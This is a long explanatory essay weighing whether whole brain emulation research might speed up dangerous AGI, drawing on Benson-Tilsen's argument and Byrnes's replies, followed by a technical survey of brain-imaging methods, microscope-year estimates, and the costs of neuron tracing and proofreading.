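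Benson-Tilsen's objection is therefore strong against training on overall performance but weaker against filling in one measurable property at a time. He answers that Holler's team recovered only one electrical property, and that changes in gene activity or cell shape over minutes, hours and days would be much harder to infer. A team that couldn't infer them would be tempted to train on overall performance instead.

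### Copying without understanding

A team could try to emulate a brain without learning anything that others might misuse. It would scan the brain in extreme detail, run the result, and disband without publishing if the copy failed. This would make sense in principle with a scanner that recorded every atom. Benson-Tilsen thinks no real project could work this way, though he admits he gives little argument for that.

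Byrnes gives a better analogy in the discussion below the essay. Even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it simulates the chip transistor by transistor. A team copying a brain would likewise have to work from the brain's logic rather than simulate every part, which means understanding that logic. *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, an essay, disputes Robin Hanson's comparison with moving software between computers. It adds that an emulator is normally much simpler than the program it runs, because otherwise it would not be worth writing. A brain emulator would have to include accurate models of living neurons, which may be the hardest part to build.

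If pure copying did work, it would presumably work on a small piece of cortex well before a whole brain. Other people could then copy a piece, enlarge it and train it.

### Leaving out the slow processes

Another proposal is to model only the brain's fast electrical signals. Some people argue that the dangerous algorithms are in the slower molecular changes, and that large brains do their important computing electrically. If they are right, a team could emulate a person without revealing how the brain learns.

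Benson-Tilsen replies that such a copy might be accurate for a second or thirty seconds, but not for ten minutes. It could not form new concepts or lasting memories. He guesses that a copy that lasts one minute would be about as useful as existing language models.

A commenter wanted to use short-lived copies of people anyway. Many copies would divide up a large problem and judge one another's work, and a copy of a particular person might be a more trustworthy judge than an arbitrary AI. Benson-Tilsen answered that thirty-second copies could not tell good work from bad, so they would have to let some very bad work through or reject almost everything. Asked how long copies would need to last for such a group to have a better than even chance of saving the world within five years, he doubted that even thirty minutes would be enough, found five or ten hours just about plausible, and thought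 a month would probably do. These are guesses about a fanciful arrangement, but they show that copies that last long enough to be useful would have to learn, so the team could not leave out the processes it had hoped to avoid.

### Keeping the project secret

The remaining possibility is a single, well-funded project that keeps its work secret until the emulation runs. Benson-Tilsen considers this implausible for such a large, long project. Staff leave and take their knowledge with them, and outsiders can learn a lot just from hearing that something is possible. Byrnes's hope that emulations might exist a year or two before other brain-like AGI also depends on very good secrecy. Payne and Marblestone's proposed initiative would instead publish all its maps. That suits a project meant to inform alignment research, but nobody could later withhold the data from an emulation project or an AI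 company.

### The exceptions

Benson-Tilsen says that he formed most of these opinions recently, is far from an expert in neuroscience, and has not tried hard to find a plan that would answer his criticisms. He lists several ways he could be wrong. Emulation might be easier than he thinks, with a direct path that skips the dangerous stages. Emulating only the brain's electrical activity might be easy and useful. AI developers might also find partial emulations harder to exploit than he expects.

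He has some sympathy for connectomics, and says he believes "a little bit" that mapping could help on balance if nobody uses it to work out how the brain learns. He hesitates because of the same dilemma as before. If the maps don't lead to a true human emulation, they lack the benefit of one, and if they do, dangerous partial emulations come first.

Another exception applies if Flourish or a similar group has already worked out the dangerous algorithms but has not yet built a dangerous AI with them. An emulation project would then have little left to reveal, and it could be worth racing to combine the algorithms with a human connectome. But the project could win that race only if it got the connectome quickly. Byrnes wants to start mapping early for this reason, so the exception supports his proposal more than Benson-Tilsen's brief remarks about connectomics do.

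### Whether brain science has helped AI

If AI developers readily take ideas from the brain, there should already be signs of it, and in the field's early years there were. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) lists the artificial neuron of McCulloch and Pitts, Hebb's rule that cells which fire together strengthen their connection, and the Hopfield networks that used this rule to store memories. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) includes an account by Blake Richards of McGill University of the rival tradition in early AI, whose researchers relied on logic and pre-programmed symbols and saw little use for neuroscience.

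Researchers disagree about how much neuroscience has contributed to AI more recently. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, credits breakthroughs in neuroscience with enabling much of deep learning. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist who analysed citations between the two fields for The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), concludes that the actual mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience, and that AI researchers mostly borrow classical concepts. An earlier citation study by Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *evolution of AI*, found that AI research was relying less and less on psychology and cognitive science. Citations can miss an influence, though, because people stop citing ideas that everyone knows. According to one of two commentaries that The Transmitter published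 on Duarte's analysis, citation graphs may underestimate what AI owes to neuroscience.

AI probably took a lot from neuroscience early on but little recently. Benson-Tilsen shares the impression that little has carried over, but says his argument does not depend on it. In his view, brain emulation has not advanced far enough to offer much worth using. That is reasonable, but it leaves the fourth step without a track record to support it.

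There is better evidence that people intend to use brain research to advance AI. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) call for investment in basic research where neuroscience and AI meet, explicitly to speed up AI. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two leading figures in deep learning, and Marblestone, who later co-wrote the request to Congress. A funder who supports this research only to make AI safer should expect others to use it to speed up AI, though it is possible to want both.

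### Whether a wiring map is a partial emulation

A connectome is a static map that nobody can run as it stands, so it is not an emulation in the ordinary sense, but it fits Benson-Tilsen's broader use of the term, which includes tools. When a commenter asked about the initiative that Payne and Marblestone propose, Benson-Tilsen answered that publishing a connectome probably makes a partial emulation significantly easier to build. Someone could emulate a mouse brain, enlarge its cortex many times over and train the result.

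Byrnes replies that a map would add little to what neuroscientists already know about the mouse cortex. He admits that even his "dream connectomics project" has some chance of making AGI arrive sooner, but he considers the chance small enough to accept for what researchers could learn from the maps about alignment. He also says that he had some role in the proposal and that a White House document on funding priorities has since cited it.

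Benson-Tilsen concedes that his argument is not mainly about projects that only make maps. He can be confident that anyone who achieved a true emulation must have had dangerous capabilities some time earlier, even without knowing which research would produce them. His argument does not justify the same confidence about one kind of research on its own, and he says he does not know whether connectomics would help AI developers. It is therefore a reason to be suspicious of brain maps, but it does not settle whether they are harmful.

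He still gives that suspicion a lot of weight. He says too many people have promised great alignment progress for a little acceleration, and funders could not tell which promises were good. He compares funders to someone at a used-car lot who knows there is probably a good deal somewhere but cannot identify it, and so should shop elsewhere. Byrnes calls this an overreaction, and thinks people should start out sceptical but still examine each proposal. Byrnes adds that AI developers can build AGI without understanding human social drives, so they have little reason to research them.

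### Whether fast AI progress makes the danger moot

Another commenter, who defends emulation, thinks AI companies are improving their systems so easily that leaks from brain research hardly matter. The commenter argues that if governments ban AGI research, emulation is the safest thing to fund, and if they don't, the companies will build superintelligence anyway. Starting with flies and mice would also let ordinary scientists test whether each emulation is accurate, and an emulated mouse would not become superintelligent however long it ran. But the commenter also notes that researchers can already read every activation inside a language model and still do not understand how it works, so a complete brain scan might teach them just as little.

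Benson-Tilsen answers that developers would not need to understand the mouse, because they could scale it up and train it, as they already do with networks they do not understand. He also argues that the defence is inconsistent. An emulated person could rescue humanity from AGI only by doing something that AI cannot yet do, such as quickly and deliberately improving their own intelligence. The project would therefore have to put that ability into a computer, and someone else could take it.

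This is a good reply, but it does not show that the ability would come in a piece that developers could use separately. The ability that sets people apart from current AI might depend on decades of learning, or on many parts working together, in which case it would appear only when an emulation was nearly complete. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether emulations could compete with purpose-built AI, even if developers distilled them into a more efficient form, which suggests that developers would have little use for incomplete ones.

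The date of AGI matters more, because an early date would reduce both the harm and the benefit of emulation research. If companies build AGI within a few years without help from brain data, partial emulations that arrive in the 2040s cannot hasten it, and a finished emulation would come too late to prevent it. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over twenty years away, but says that almost nobody agrees with him. Byrnes puts the chance that it is that far away just below half.

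A ban on AGI research would change this, because emulation would have time to mature. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds that most of the value of investing in emulation comes from a scenario with a global moratorium. But leaks would also do the most damage in that scenario, because brain research could supply the new algorithms that the moratorium was meant to hold back. Benson-Tilsen rejects the defender's plan to ban AGI and fund emulation, on the grounds that emulation research is itself AGI research.

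## Can a whole mammalian brain be imaged?

Nobody has yet imaged a whole mammalian brain finely enough to trace its neurons and find their synapses. The largest mapped blocks measure about one cubic millimetre, compared with about 500 for a whole mouse brain and 1.2 million for a human one. Researchers have to fix the brain, stain it, slice or swell it, and then image it. The leading methods destroy the brain. If a step goes wrong with a mouse, researchers can start again with another, but a team that wanted to emulate a particular person would have only one attempt.

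### How fine the images must be

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, but the gap between its two cells is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and some run for centimetres through a dense tangle of others. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore say that voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, usually need to be 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. With 50-nanometre voxels, a thin axon would be only one voxel wide, and software could not separate it from its neighbour.

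Imaging a millimetre of axon every 20 nanometres takes 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can cause the tracing to follow the wrong cell. Halving the edge length of each voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight and the imaging time by about eight. At 20 nanometres, a scan of a human brain would contain 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels. A photograph of the Earth's entire surface would have as many pixels if each covered about 3.4 square millimetres.

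### Fixing and staining

Brain tissue starts to decay within minutes of death. Researchers avoid this in mice by anaesthetising the animal and pumping fixative through its blood vessels. Song, Feng and Helmstaedter (2023), in *High-contrast en bloc staining of mouse whole-brain and human brain samples*, started the pump within 30 seconds of cutting the diaphragm. Researchers can't do this to a living person, so a human brain would normally begin to deteriorate before the fixative reached it. Fixation combined with storage at very low temperatures preserves the fine structure of entire brains, according to *In situ X-ray-assisted electron microscopy staining for large biological samples* (2022).

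Unstained tissue gives very little contrast in an electron microscope, so researchers soak it in osmium tetroxide and other heavy-metal compounds, which collect in cell membranes and make them stand out. The metals diffuse inwards from the surface, so the outside of a large sample can stain heavily while the centre stays pale. *Progress Towards Mammalian Whole-Brain Cellular Connectomics* (2016) describes the first method for staining a whole mouse brain, which Mikula and Denk had developed. Song and colleagues considered the early attempts promising but saw no reliable method for samples that large, so they set out to find one.

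Leaving a brain in osmium long enough for the osmium to reach the centre damaged the outer cortex, where cells lost much of their contents. This damage was visible under an electron microscope but not in X-ray scans. Chilling the solution to 4 °C prevented the damage. Large samples then broke apart around a later bath, probably because of osmotic pressure, until the team added another osmium step that made the tissue sturdier. The resin that has to fill a brain before anyone can slice it also tended to thicken before it reached the middle, so the team kept it cold and thinned it with a little acetone. Staining one whole brain takes about five weeks, and drying it and embedding it in resin takes about four more.

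Axons at the centre of a stained half-brain were about as easy to trace as those in a small control block, but two kinds of damage remained. The walls of larger blood vessels came away from the surrounding tissue, and small cracks occasionally appeared in deep regions with many myelinated fibres (axons with a fatty insulating sheath). The brainstem has many such fibres, so these cracks could affect some of the circuits that Byrnes most wants to map.

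The largest human sample that Song and colleagues stained measured 12 cubic millimetres. Stain takes about four times as long to diffuse twice as far, so staining a human brain in one piece is impractical. Researchers would have to cut it into slabs first and later match every severed axon to its continuation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that samples a millimetre thick give reliable results, but that cutting such slices smoothly becomes harder as brains get bigger.

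### Slicing for the electron microscope

In the most common procedure, a diamond knife cuts the stained block into slices 30 to 40 nanometres thick, and a machine collects them on tape for imaging. Other laboratories image the surface of the block, remove a thin layer with a knife or an ion beam, and image the new surface. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives sharper detail in depth, but it destroys each layer, whereas slices on tape can be imaged again.

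A mouse brain would yield 12.5 million slices, each one square millimetre in area and 40 nanometres thick. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) calculate that one existing machine, which collects over 4,000 slices a day, would need about eight and a half years to collect them all. With wider knives, 200 machines could slice a mouse brain in under two days and a human brain in about eleven years.

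Damage is a more serious problem than speed. Slices can fold, warp, tear or go missing. Tracing can often continue past one missing slice, since a neuron looks much the same on either side of it. If several neighbouring slices are missing, a thin axon may have moved sideways by more than its own width, and the images no longer show which fibre beyond the gap is its continuation. Collins and colleagues assume in their calculations that laboratories can keep such losses low, but the evidence for this comes from much smaller samples. Song and colleagues cut 2,733 slices from their human sample, a depth of only about a tenth of a millimetre.

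The fastest scanning microscopes split their electron beam into 91 beams that work in parallel. They can record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but they average only 100 to 200 million a second over round-the-clock operation because they have to stop for maintenance and sample changes. Better automation could therefore speed up imaging considerably without a better microscope.

### Swelling the tissue

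A light microscope normally cannot resolve details finer than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets round this limit by enlarging the tissue. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, used it to trace all the neurons in small blocks of mouse brain and identify their synapses, which light microscopy had not previously achieved. Their method, called LICONN, works as follows:

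1. Researchers fix the brain with a solution that includes acrylamide, one of the ingredients of the gel, and cut it into slices 50 micrometres thick. They treat the slices with epoxides, which attach chemical anchors to the proteins.
2. They soak each slice in acrylamide and sodium acrylate and start a reaction that links these molecules into a gel. The gel forms throughout the tissue, and the anchors tie the proteins to it.
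3. They heat the slice to 95 °C in detergent, which breaks the tissue's own structure so that it no longer resists stretching. In pure water, the electrically charged gel swells and carries the proteins with it, to about four times the original length in every direction.
4. They add a second gel that does not swell, to hold the tissue at its new size, and then a third that does. The tissue ends up about 16 times its original length.
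5. They stain it with a dye that binds to proteins in general, which makes the cells visible.

The microscope could resolve about 280 nanometres across the image and 730 in depth, which correspond to about 20 and 50 nanometres in the tissue before its 16-fold expansion. The team imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, using a type of microscope that many laboratories already own. In a separate test, two people traced 37 stretches of axon without seeing a fluorescent marker that showed the axons' true course. They made one error over a total length of 0.88 millimetres. This is encouraging, though a long axon would give many more chances for error.

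LICONN can also show molecules that electron microscopy misses. After the first expansion, researchers add antibodies that each attach to a particular protein. Tavakoli and colleagues used them to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, and to locate a glutamate receptor, a calcium channel and direct electrical connections between astrocytes, a type of glial cell. They also labelled neurons that contain somatostatin, a neuropeptide, and showed that the method works on tissue from the hypothalamus. This is close to the chemical labelling that Byrnes hopes for. But the microscope can image only a few labels at once, and the preparation destroys some of the sites that antibodies recognise.

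Expansion is not perfectly even. The average factor was 15.4, with a standard deviation of about 11 per cent between samples, and the results depended on the quality of each batch of sodium acrylate. Collins and colleagues warn of distortions over long distances and of damage from handling the gels. Smooth distortion should do little harm to a wiring map, because a stretched axon still connects to the same cells. Tears do more harm, and uneven swelling makes neighbouring pieces harder to join.

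Size is another difficulty. At 16-fold expansion, a mouse brain would fill about two litres and a human brain about five cubic metres. Collins and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no proper way to section brain tissue for this method, either before or after expansion. Tavakoli and colleagues have since solved part of the problem. They imaged the top of an expanded gel, shaved off most of what they had imaged, and then imaged the next layer so that it overlapped with the last. Twelve rounds gave a continuous volume that was about 0.2 millimetres deep before expansion. But researchers still have to slice the brain before they expand it, and those cuts go through tissue that nobody has imaged. The chemistry seems to work on slices 0.3 millimetres thick, but even at that thickness, a mouse brain a centimetre long would need more than thirty cuts.

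Wang and colleagues avoided cutting expanded tissue by using a gel that dissolves under ultraviolet light. According to Collins and colleagues, the team imaged a layer, dissolved it with a thin sheet of light and repeated the process. In ten days they imaged a mouse olfactory bulb that had been expanded twofold in each dimension, from about 32 cubic millimetres to 259. The images were detailed enough to trace axons but too coarse to show some dendrites (the branches on which neurons receive signals) and synapses.

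### Imaging with X-rays

X-rays travel much further through tissue than electrons, so researchers can image a thick piece without slicing it. They rotate the sample in the beam and compute its interior from many views, as in a hospital CT scan. The intact sample can then go into an electron microscope. In *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure*, Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues (2025) showed that the technique can resolve individual synapses. They embedded the tissue in a radiation-resistant resin and cooled it. Zanichelli and colleagues put the resulting resolution at better than 40 nanometres.

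Sharper X-ray images require a higher dose of radiation, which damages the tissue. In theory, this may limit resolution to about 10 nanometres for frozen samples. Imaging generally requires a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped particle accelerator, and far more teams apply for time on these machines than can get it. Zanichelli and colleagues think X-ray imaging would also need much better detectors before it could cover a whole mammalian brain. Researchers often use the same heavy-metal stains as for electron microscopy, as in *Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic and holographic nanotomography of metal-stained neuronal tissue* (2025), so they face the same staining problems and get little molecular information. The SYNAPSE consortium aims to image a whole human brain with X-rays at 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to follow thin axons.

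| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy | X-ray microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | About 4 nm within a slice, 30–40 nm between slices | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth (LICONN) | Better than 40 nm in small samples |
| Speed of one machine | 100–200 million voxels a second on average | 17 million voxels a second (LICONN) | Depends on scarce synchrotron time and on detectors |
| Molecular information | Very little | Many proteins, a few at a time | Little with the usual stains |
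| Largest volume | About 1 mm³ | 0.001 mm³ with LICONN; about 32 mm³ in coarser images | 0.06 mm³ at just under 100 nm |

### Counting in microscope-years

At a resolution of 10 nanometres, an image of a whole mouse brain has 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. A 91-beam electron microscope that averages 200 million voxels a second records about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ voxels in a year of continuous work. Imaging the brain would therefore take about 80 microscope-years (80 years for one microscope, or four years for twenty). A human brain is about 2,400 times larger and would take about 190,000 microscope-years. If the average were 100 million voxels a second, these times would double.

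Plans for actual projects suggest that 80 is optimistic. The Allen Institute in Seattle intends to use two such machines to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in a five-year project. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain over the same period would take 40 to 50 machines, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. Scaling up the Allen Institute's project proportionally would take 100 machines, so the lower estimate presumably allows for time that the institute's two machines will not spend imaging.

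At 0.001 cubic millimetres every 6.5 hours, a LICONN microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a mouse brain would take about 380 microscope-years and a human brain about 900,000. But Tavakoli and colleagues did not optimise their equipment for speed, and much faster light microscopes exist. ExA-SPIM, which illuminates expanded tissue with a thin sheet of light, records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times as many as LICONN. At that speed and LICONN's resolution, a mouse brain would take about 7 microscope-years and a human brain about 16,000.

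Nobody has built such a microscope. Much of ExA-SPIM's speed comes from a lens that covers a wide area at modest resolution. Collins and colleagues calculate that even with 24-fold expansion, its voxels would measure about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres in the original tissue, which is probably too coarse. Zanichelli and colleagues are more hopeful about a new lens. They expect it to resolve 50 nanometres across the image with up to 12-fold expansion, which is still coarser than LICONN. Expansion also spreads the dye through about 4,000 times the original volume, so a faster microscope may not collect enough light.

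Collins and colleagues reach a similar figure in a different way. They suppose that Wang's team could expand the tissue 4.5-fold instead of twofold, and estimate 4.7 microscope-years for a mouse and about 11,400 for a human. This agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because they treat the size of a voxel as if it were the resolution, which they acknowledge gives a best case. If light blurs everything finer than 250 nanometres, 4.5-fold expansion lowers the limit only to about 55 nanometres, slightly more than the width of the thinnest axons. Smaller voxels would not remove this blur. With two other light-sheet microscopes and 24-fold expansion, their estimates for a human brain range from 373,000 to 545,000 microscope-years.

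| Method | Mouse brain, microscope-years | Human brain, microscope-years | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 80 | 190,000 | The machines exist |
| LICONN as published | 380 | 900,000 | Works on 0.001 mm³ |
| LICONN with optics as fast as ExA-SPIM | 7 | 16,000 | Untested |
| Wang's method with 4.5-fold expansion | 4.7 | 11,400 | Untested and probably too coarse |
| Other light-sheet microscopes with 24-fold expansion | 155–227 | 373,000–545,000 | Untested |

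The first two rows use different voxel sizes. At LICONN's larger voxel size, electron microscopes would need only about 78,000 microscope-years to image a human brain, so each is more than ten times as fast as the published LICONN set-up. Electron microscopes also cost far more. One multi-beam machine costs about $4 million, enough to buy at least sixteen microscopes like ExA-SPIM.

### Imaging programmes in 2026

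In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year programme with $150 million for eleven projects. The Allen Institute's project is one of them and covers a loop of circuits joining the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. Another, led by Harvard, aims to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. Changes in NIH funding seem to have affected the Harvard project in early 2025, but the technical work appeared to be continuing. Both volumes lie mostly in what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem, so mapping them will reveal little about the hypothalamus.

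On its website in 2026, the Allen Institute describes electron microscopy of an entire mouse brain as reasonable "in the coming year". This is a statement about feasibility, and nobody appears to have announced that such a scan has begun. The institute considers electron microscopy of a human brain impossible because of the amount of data. Instead, it is using expansion and light-sheet microscopy to map the larger myelinated axons, first in blocks of a few centimetres and eventually in the whole human brain. Nobody has yet followed a single axon from its source to its target through human white matter. The map would show the brain's long-distance routes but not its synapses.

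Long axons also make it risky to map a steering region on its own. The Allen Institute's *out of the blue* (2026) reports the longest brain cell yet measured in a mouse, which researchers found while studying the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of neurons in the brainstem. A map of the brainstem alone would leave out many of such a cell's targets.

Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome published in 2024. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Bock wants to build an electron microscopy pipeline for smaller projects, including comparisons, rather than attempt another "Mount Everest". Researchers without their own equipment could request projects. The pipeline will not image a whole mammalian brain, but it could suit someone who wants to compare one hypothalamic circuit across several species.

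### What more money could solve

Money could solve most of the remaining problems with imaging a mouse brain by electron microscopy. A team at Princeton has built four microscopes, at about $500,000 each, that save time by moving the electron beam more often than the sample. Collins and colleagues calculate that $100 million would buy 200 of them, which could image a mouse brain in about eight months if they ran continuously. At the 65 per cent uptime the Princeton team assumes, it would take about a year. But even with slices of nine square millimetres, a laboratory would have to cut and collect about 1.4 million of them without losing several in a row, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

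Expansion microscopy still needs inventions to make the gel chemistry work in thicker tissue, make the first cuts without losing axons, and combine fine resolution with much greater speed. No known physical law rules these out, and with them, imaging a mouse brain would be a modest project. Payne and Marblestone want to use technology like E11 Bio's for their five-brain initiative. E11 Bio expands tissue only fivefold and uses protein barcodes to help with tracing. Its published demonstration covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres. The initiative's first-year pilot would cover 1,000 times that volume, and the mouse brain due in its second year would cover 50,000 times that volume.

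Imaging a whole human brain is much further off. Ten thousand 91-beam electron microscopes would need 19 years to do it, and only a handful of facilities have even several fast machines. Collins and colleagues guess that expansion microscopy might make a human connectome feasible in about 25 to 50 years, but they call this highly uncertain and recommend exploring X-ray methods before any enormous investment. Byrnes hopes for whole human connectomes in the 2030s, which would require much faster progress. Even if the scan took only 16,000 microscope-years, finishing it in five years would require 3,200 microscopes of a kind that nobody has built. The team would also need to practise on many animal brains first, because it could not replace a damaged slab of the person's brain or later add a molecular label it had left out.

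## Tracing the neurons and paying for it

A finished scan is a stack of pictures in which nothing marks where one neuron ends and the next begins. Researchers still have to trace every cell through the stack and record which others it connects to, and so far this has cost much more than taking the pictures. In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, estimated the cost of a mouse connectome using the methods of the time. Schons quotes its estimates as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. How soon whole-brain maps could arrive therefore depends heavily on how much of the correction can be automated.

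### From pictures to connections

Software first has to align the pictures. Slices shift, rotate and stretch on their way to the microscope, so a program finds features shared by neighbouring pictures and warps the pictures until those features line up. In 2020, Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a laboratory in Virginia, released a map of about half a female fruit fly's brain. The aligned images formed a block of 26 trillion voxels, according to Google Research's *Releasing the Drosophila Hemibrain Connectome*.

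In the next step, segmentation, a neural network divides the block into separate cells. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes Google's method, the flood-filling network. It starts from a single voxel inside a cell and determines which surrounding voxels belong to the same cell. It then repeats this from the voxels it has just added, like the fill tool in a drawing program, until it reaches the cell's membrane on every side.

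Another network finds the synapses and marks the sending and receiving side of each one. A program then looks up which cells the two sides belong to and lists a connection between them. In FlyWire, the online project where researchers proofread a map of a female fly's brain, software detected more than 50 million synapses. Software also predicted the neurotransmitter of most of the fly's neurons from how their synapses look in electron microscope images. Researchers can therefore use these images to learn some chemistry that people cannot see by eye, though they first need examples of neurons whose transmitter they already know.

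In the last step, proofreading, people look at the traced shapes in three dimensions, compare suspicious places with the original images, and cut or join pieces. They do not check everything, and *Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automating this step, describes ensuring that a whole segmentation is correct as intractable. Teams instead aim for a chosen level of completeness, which they often measure roughly by the share of synapses on pieces large enough to identify as a particular neuron. A "complete" connectome can therefore lack many connections. If 90 per cent of the sending sides and 90 per cent of the receiving sides lie on identified neurons, and the gaps are independent, only 81 per cent of synapses have both sides on identified neurons.

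### Splits and merges

*AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) defines two kinds of mistake that tracing software makes. A split error separates pieces of the same neuron, and a merge error joins pieces of different neurons.

If the software splits a twig with twenty synapses from its neuron, those connections are missing until someone reattaches the twig, but the rest of the neuron is still correct. A merge adds connections that don't exist. Suppose two neurons each receive signals from 1,000 cells and send signals to 1,000 others, with no overlap. Together they provide 2 million routes from an input cell to an output cell. If the software merges them near their cell bodies, the map shows one neuron with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, which makes 4 million routes. Half of these are false, and the list of connections doesn't show which half.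 If a third such neuron is merged in, two-thirds are false.

Merges could be especially misleading in the hypothalamus, where neighbouring cells can serve different drives. If the software joined a neuron involved in hunger to one involved in aggression, a researcher might spend months trying to explain a link that doesn't exist.

### Why correction costs so much

Fly neurons are small, and Schons says that proofreading one takes 20 to 30 minutes. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) reports that the latest fly map has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 32 minutes per neuron, roughly in line with Schons's estimate. The earlier map of a female fly's brain cost more than $40 million, and Balwit attributes about 95 per cent of that to proofreading.

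Mammalian neurons are much larger and have more branches. Schons estimates that correcting a mouse neuron takes 40 hours or more. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024), who mapped about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At 3.5 hours each, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years. The true figure is probably higher, because most long axons leave such a small sample, so nobody had to follow them to the end.

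The Wellcome estimate for a mouse brain works out at $100 to $300 for each of its 70 million neurons, well below Schons's estimate of about $1,000 to proofread a rodent neuron. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the Wellcome report's lower estimate of the labour as 300,000 person-years, or less than nine hours per neuron. At 40 hours and $1,000 per neuron, proofreading a mouse brain would take 1.4 million person-years and cost $70 billion. The Wellcome estimate therefore seems to depend on proofreading becoming either faster or less thorough.

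Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, says that proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of the total cost. That is slightly too high, because Payne's own breakdown of the Wellcome figures includes another $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. Including that amount brings the share to between 86 and 95 per cent, so proofreading is still by far the largest expense.

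### Software that judges shapes

Google Research released a tracing system called PATHFINDER in 2025. It looks at the shape of a whole stretch of neuron, as a human proofreader would, and works in four steps:

1. It divides the images into pieces smaller than whole neurons, so that most of the errors at this stage are splits.
2. It proposes ways to join the pieces.
3. A neural network called SHAPE examines the surface of each proposed join and judges whether a real neuron could look like that. SHAPE learned to do this from correctly traced axons and from false examples, which researchers made by merging pieces of different cells.
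4. It searches for the combination of joins that gives the most plausible neurons.

Google tested PATHFINDER on a block of mouse cortex in which people had already corrected every axon. PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier software. Rieger and colleagues then improved SHAPE with artificial neurons. They trained a generator, MoGen, to produce false shapes like the ones SHAPE learns from, and used these for 10 per cent of the false examples. Errors fell by 4.4 per cent, from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre of axon, mainly because there were fewer merges. When artificial shapes made up half of the examples, SHAPE did slightly worse than with none. When SHAPE learned from artificial shapes alone, its score for telling real shapes from false ones fell from about 94 per cent to 67.

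These error rates were measured in only one block of cortex, which also supplied the axons used to train SHAPE. Errors could be more common in the hypothalamus or brainstem, where neurons have different shapes. Even at 0.76 errors per millimetre, a tracing of an axon with ten centimetres of branches would contain about 76 errors.

Google's reported savings are forecasts. It estimates that people could proofread a mouse brain up to 84 times faster with PATHFINDER, but nobody has proofread a whole one by either method, so the comparison is with earlier estimates. Dividing Wellcome's figure of 300,000 person-years by 84 gives about 3,600. Rieger and colleagues estimate that MoGen would save another 4.4 per cent of that, or 157 person-years. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take about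 3,700 person-years.

Rieger and colleagues say that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of wiring, and that tracing it therefore produces millions of errors. If the length is four kilometres and the rest of the brain is similar, tracing a whole mouse brain would produce about 1.5 billion errors, and 3,600 person-years would give proofreaders 17 seconds for each. A proofreader might rejoin an obvious split in that time but could hardly untangle a merge, so the forecast probably depends on leaving many minor errors uncorrected.

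If the 84-fold saving is real, Wellcome's estimate of $7–21 billion for proofreading would fall to $83–250 million. Proofreading would then cost no more than imaging with electron microscopes.

### Neurons with barcodes

E11 Bio wants to make neighbouring neurons look different before anyone traces them. Its method, PRISM, uses harmless viruses to deliver 18 protein tags into the brain of a living mouse. Each neuron makes a random subset of the tags. Researchers later remove the brain, expand the tissue and wash it with sets of antibodies that glow in different colours. Each antibody sticks to one tag, so after several rounds of washing and imaging, the researchers know which tags each neuron contains. This combination is the neuron's barcode, and it should be the same along the whole axon. If the tracing breaks, software can look for a nearby piece with a matching barcode. Barcodes might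 also help researchers rejoin axons that they cut when slicing the brain.

With 18 tags, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. A mouse has many more neurons than that, so about 270 neurons would share each barcode on average. This matters little if those neurons are far apart, because the software only has to compare pieces close to the break. A more serious difficulty is that some barcodes may be much more common than others. If every neuron makes each tag with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that two neurons have the same barcode is:

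(p² + (1 − p)²)¹⁸

If p is one half, the chance is 1 in 262,144. If p is only 0.2, most neurons make just a few tags, and the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. The microscope will also misread some tags. If it misreads 2 per cent of them, about 30 per cent of barcodes will contain at least one mistake. The software therefore has to accept near matches, which makes it more likely to confuse two neurons.

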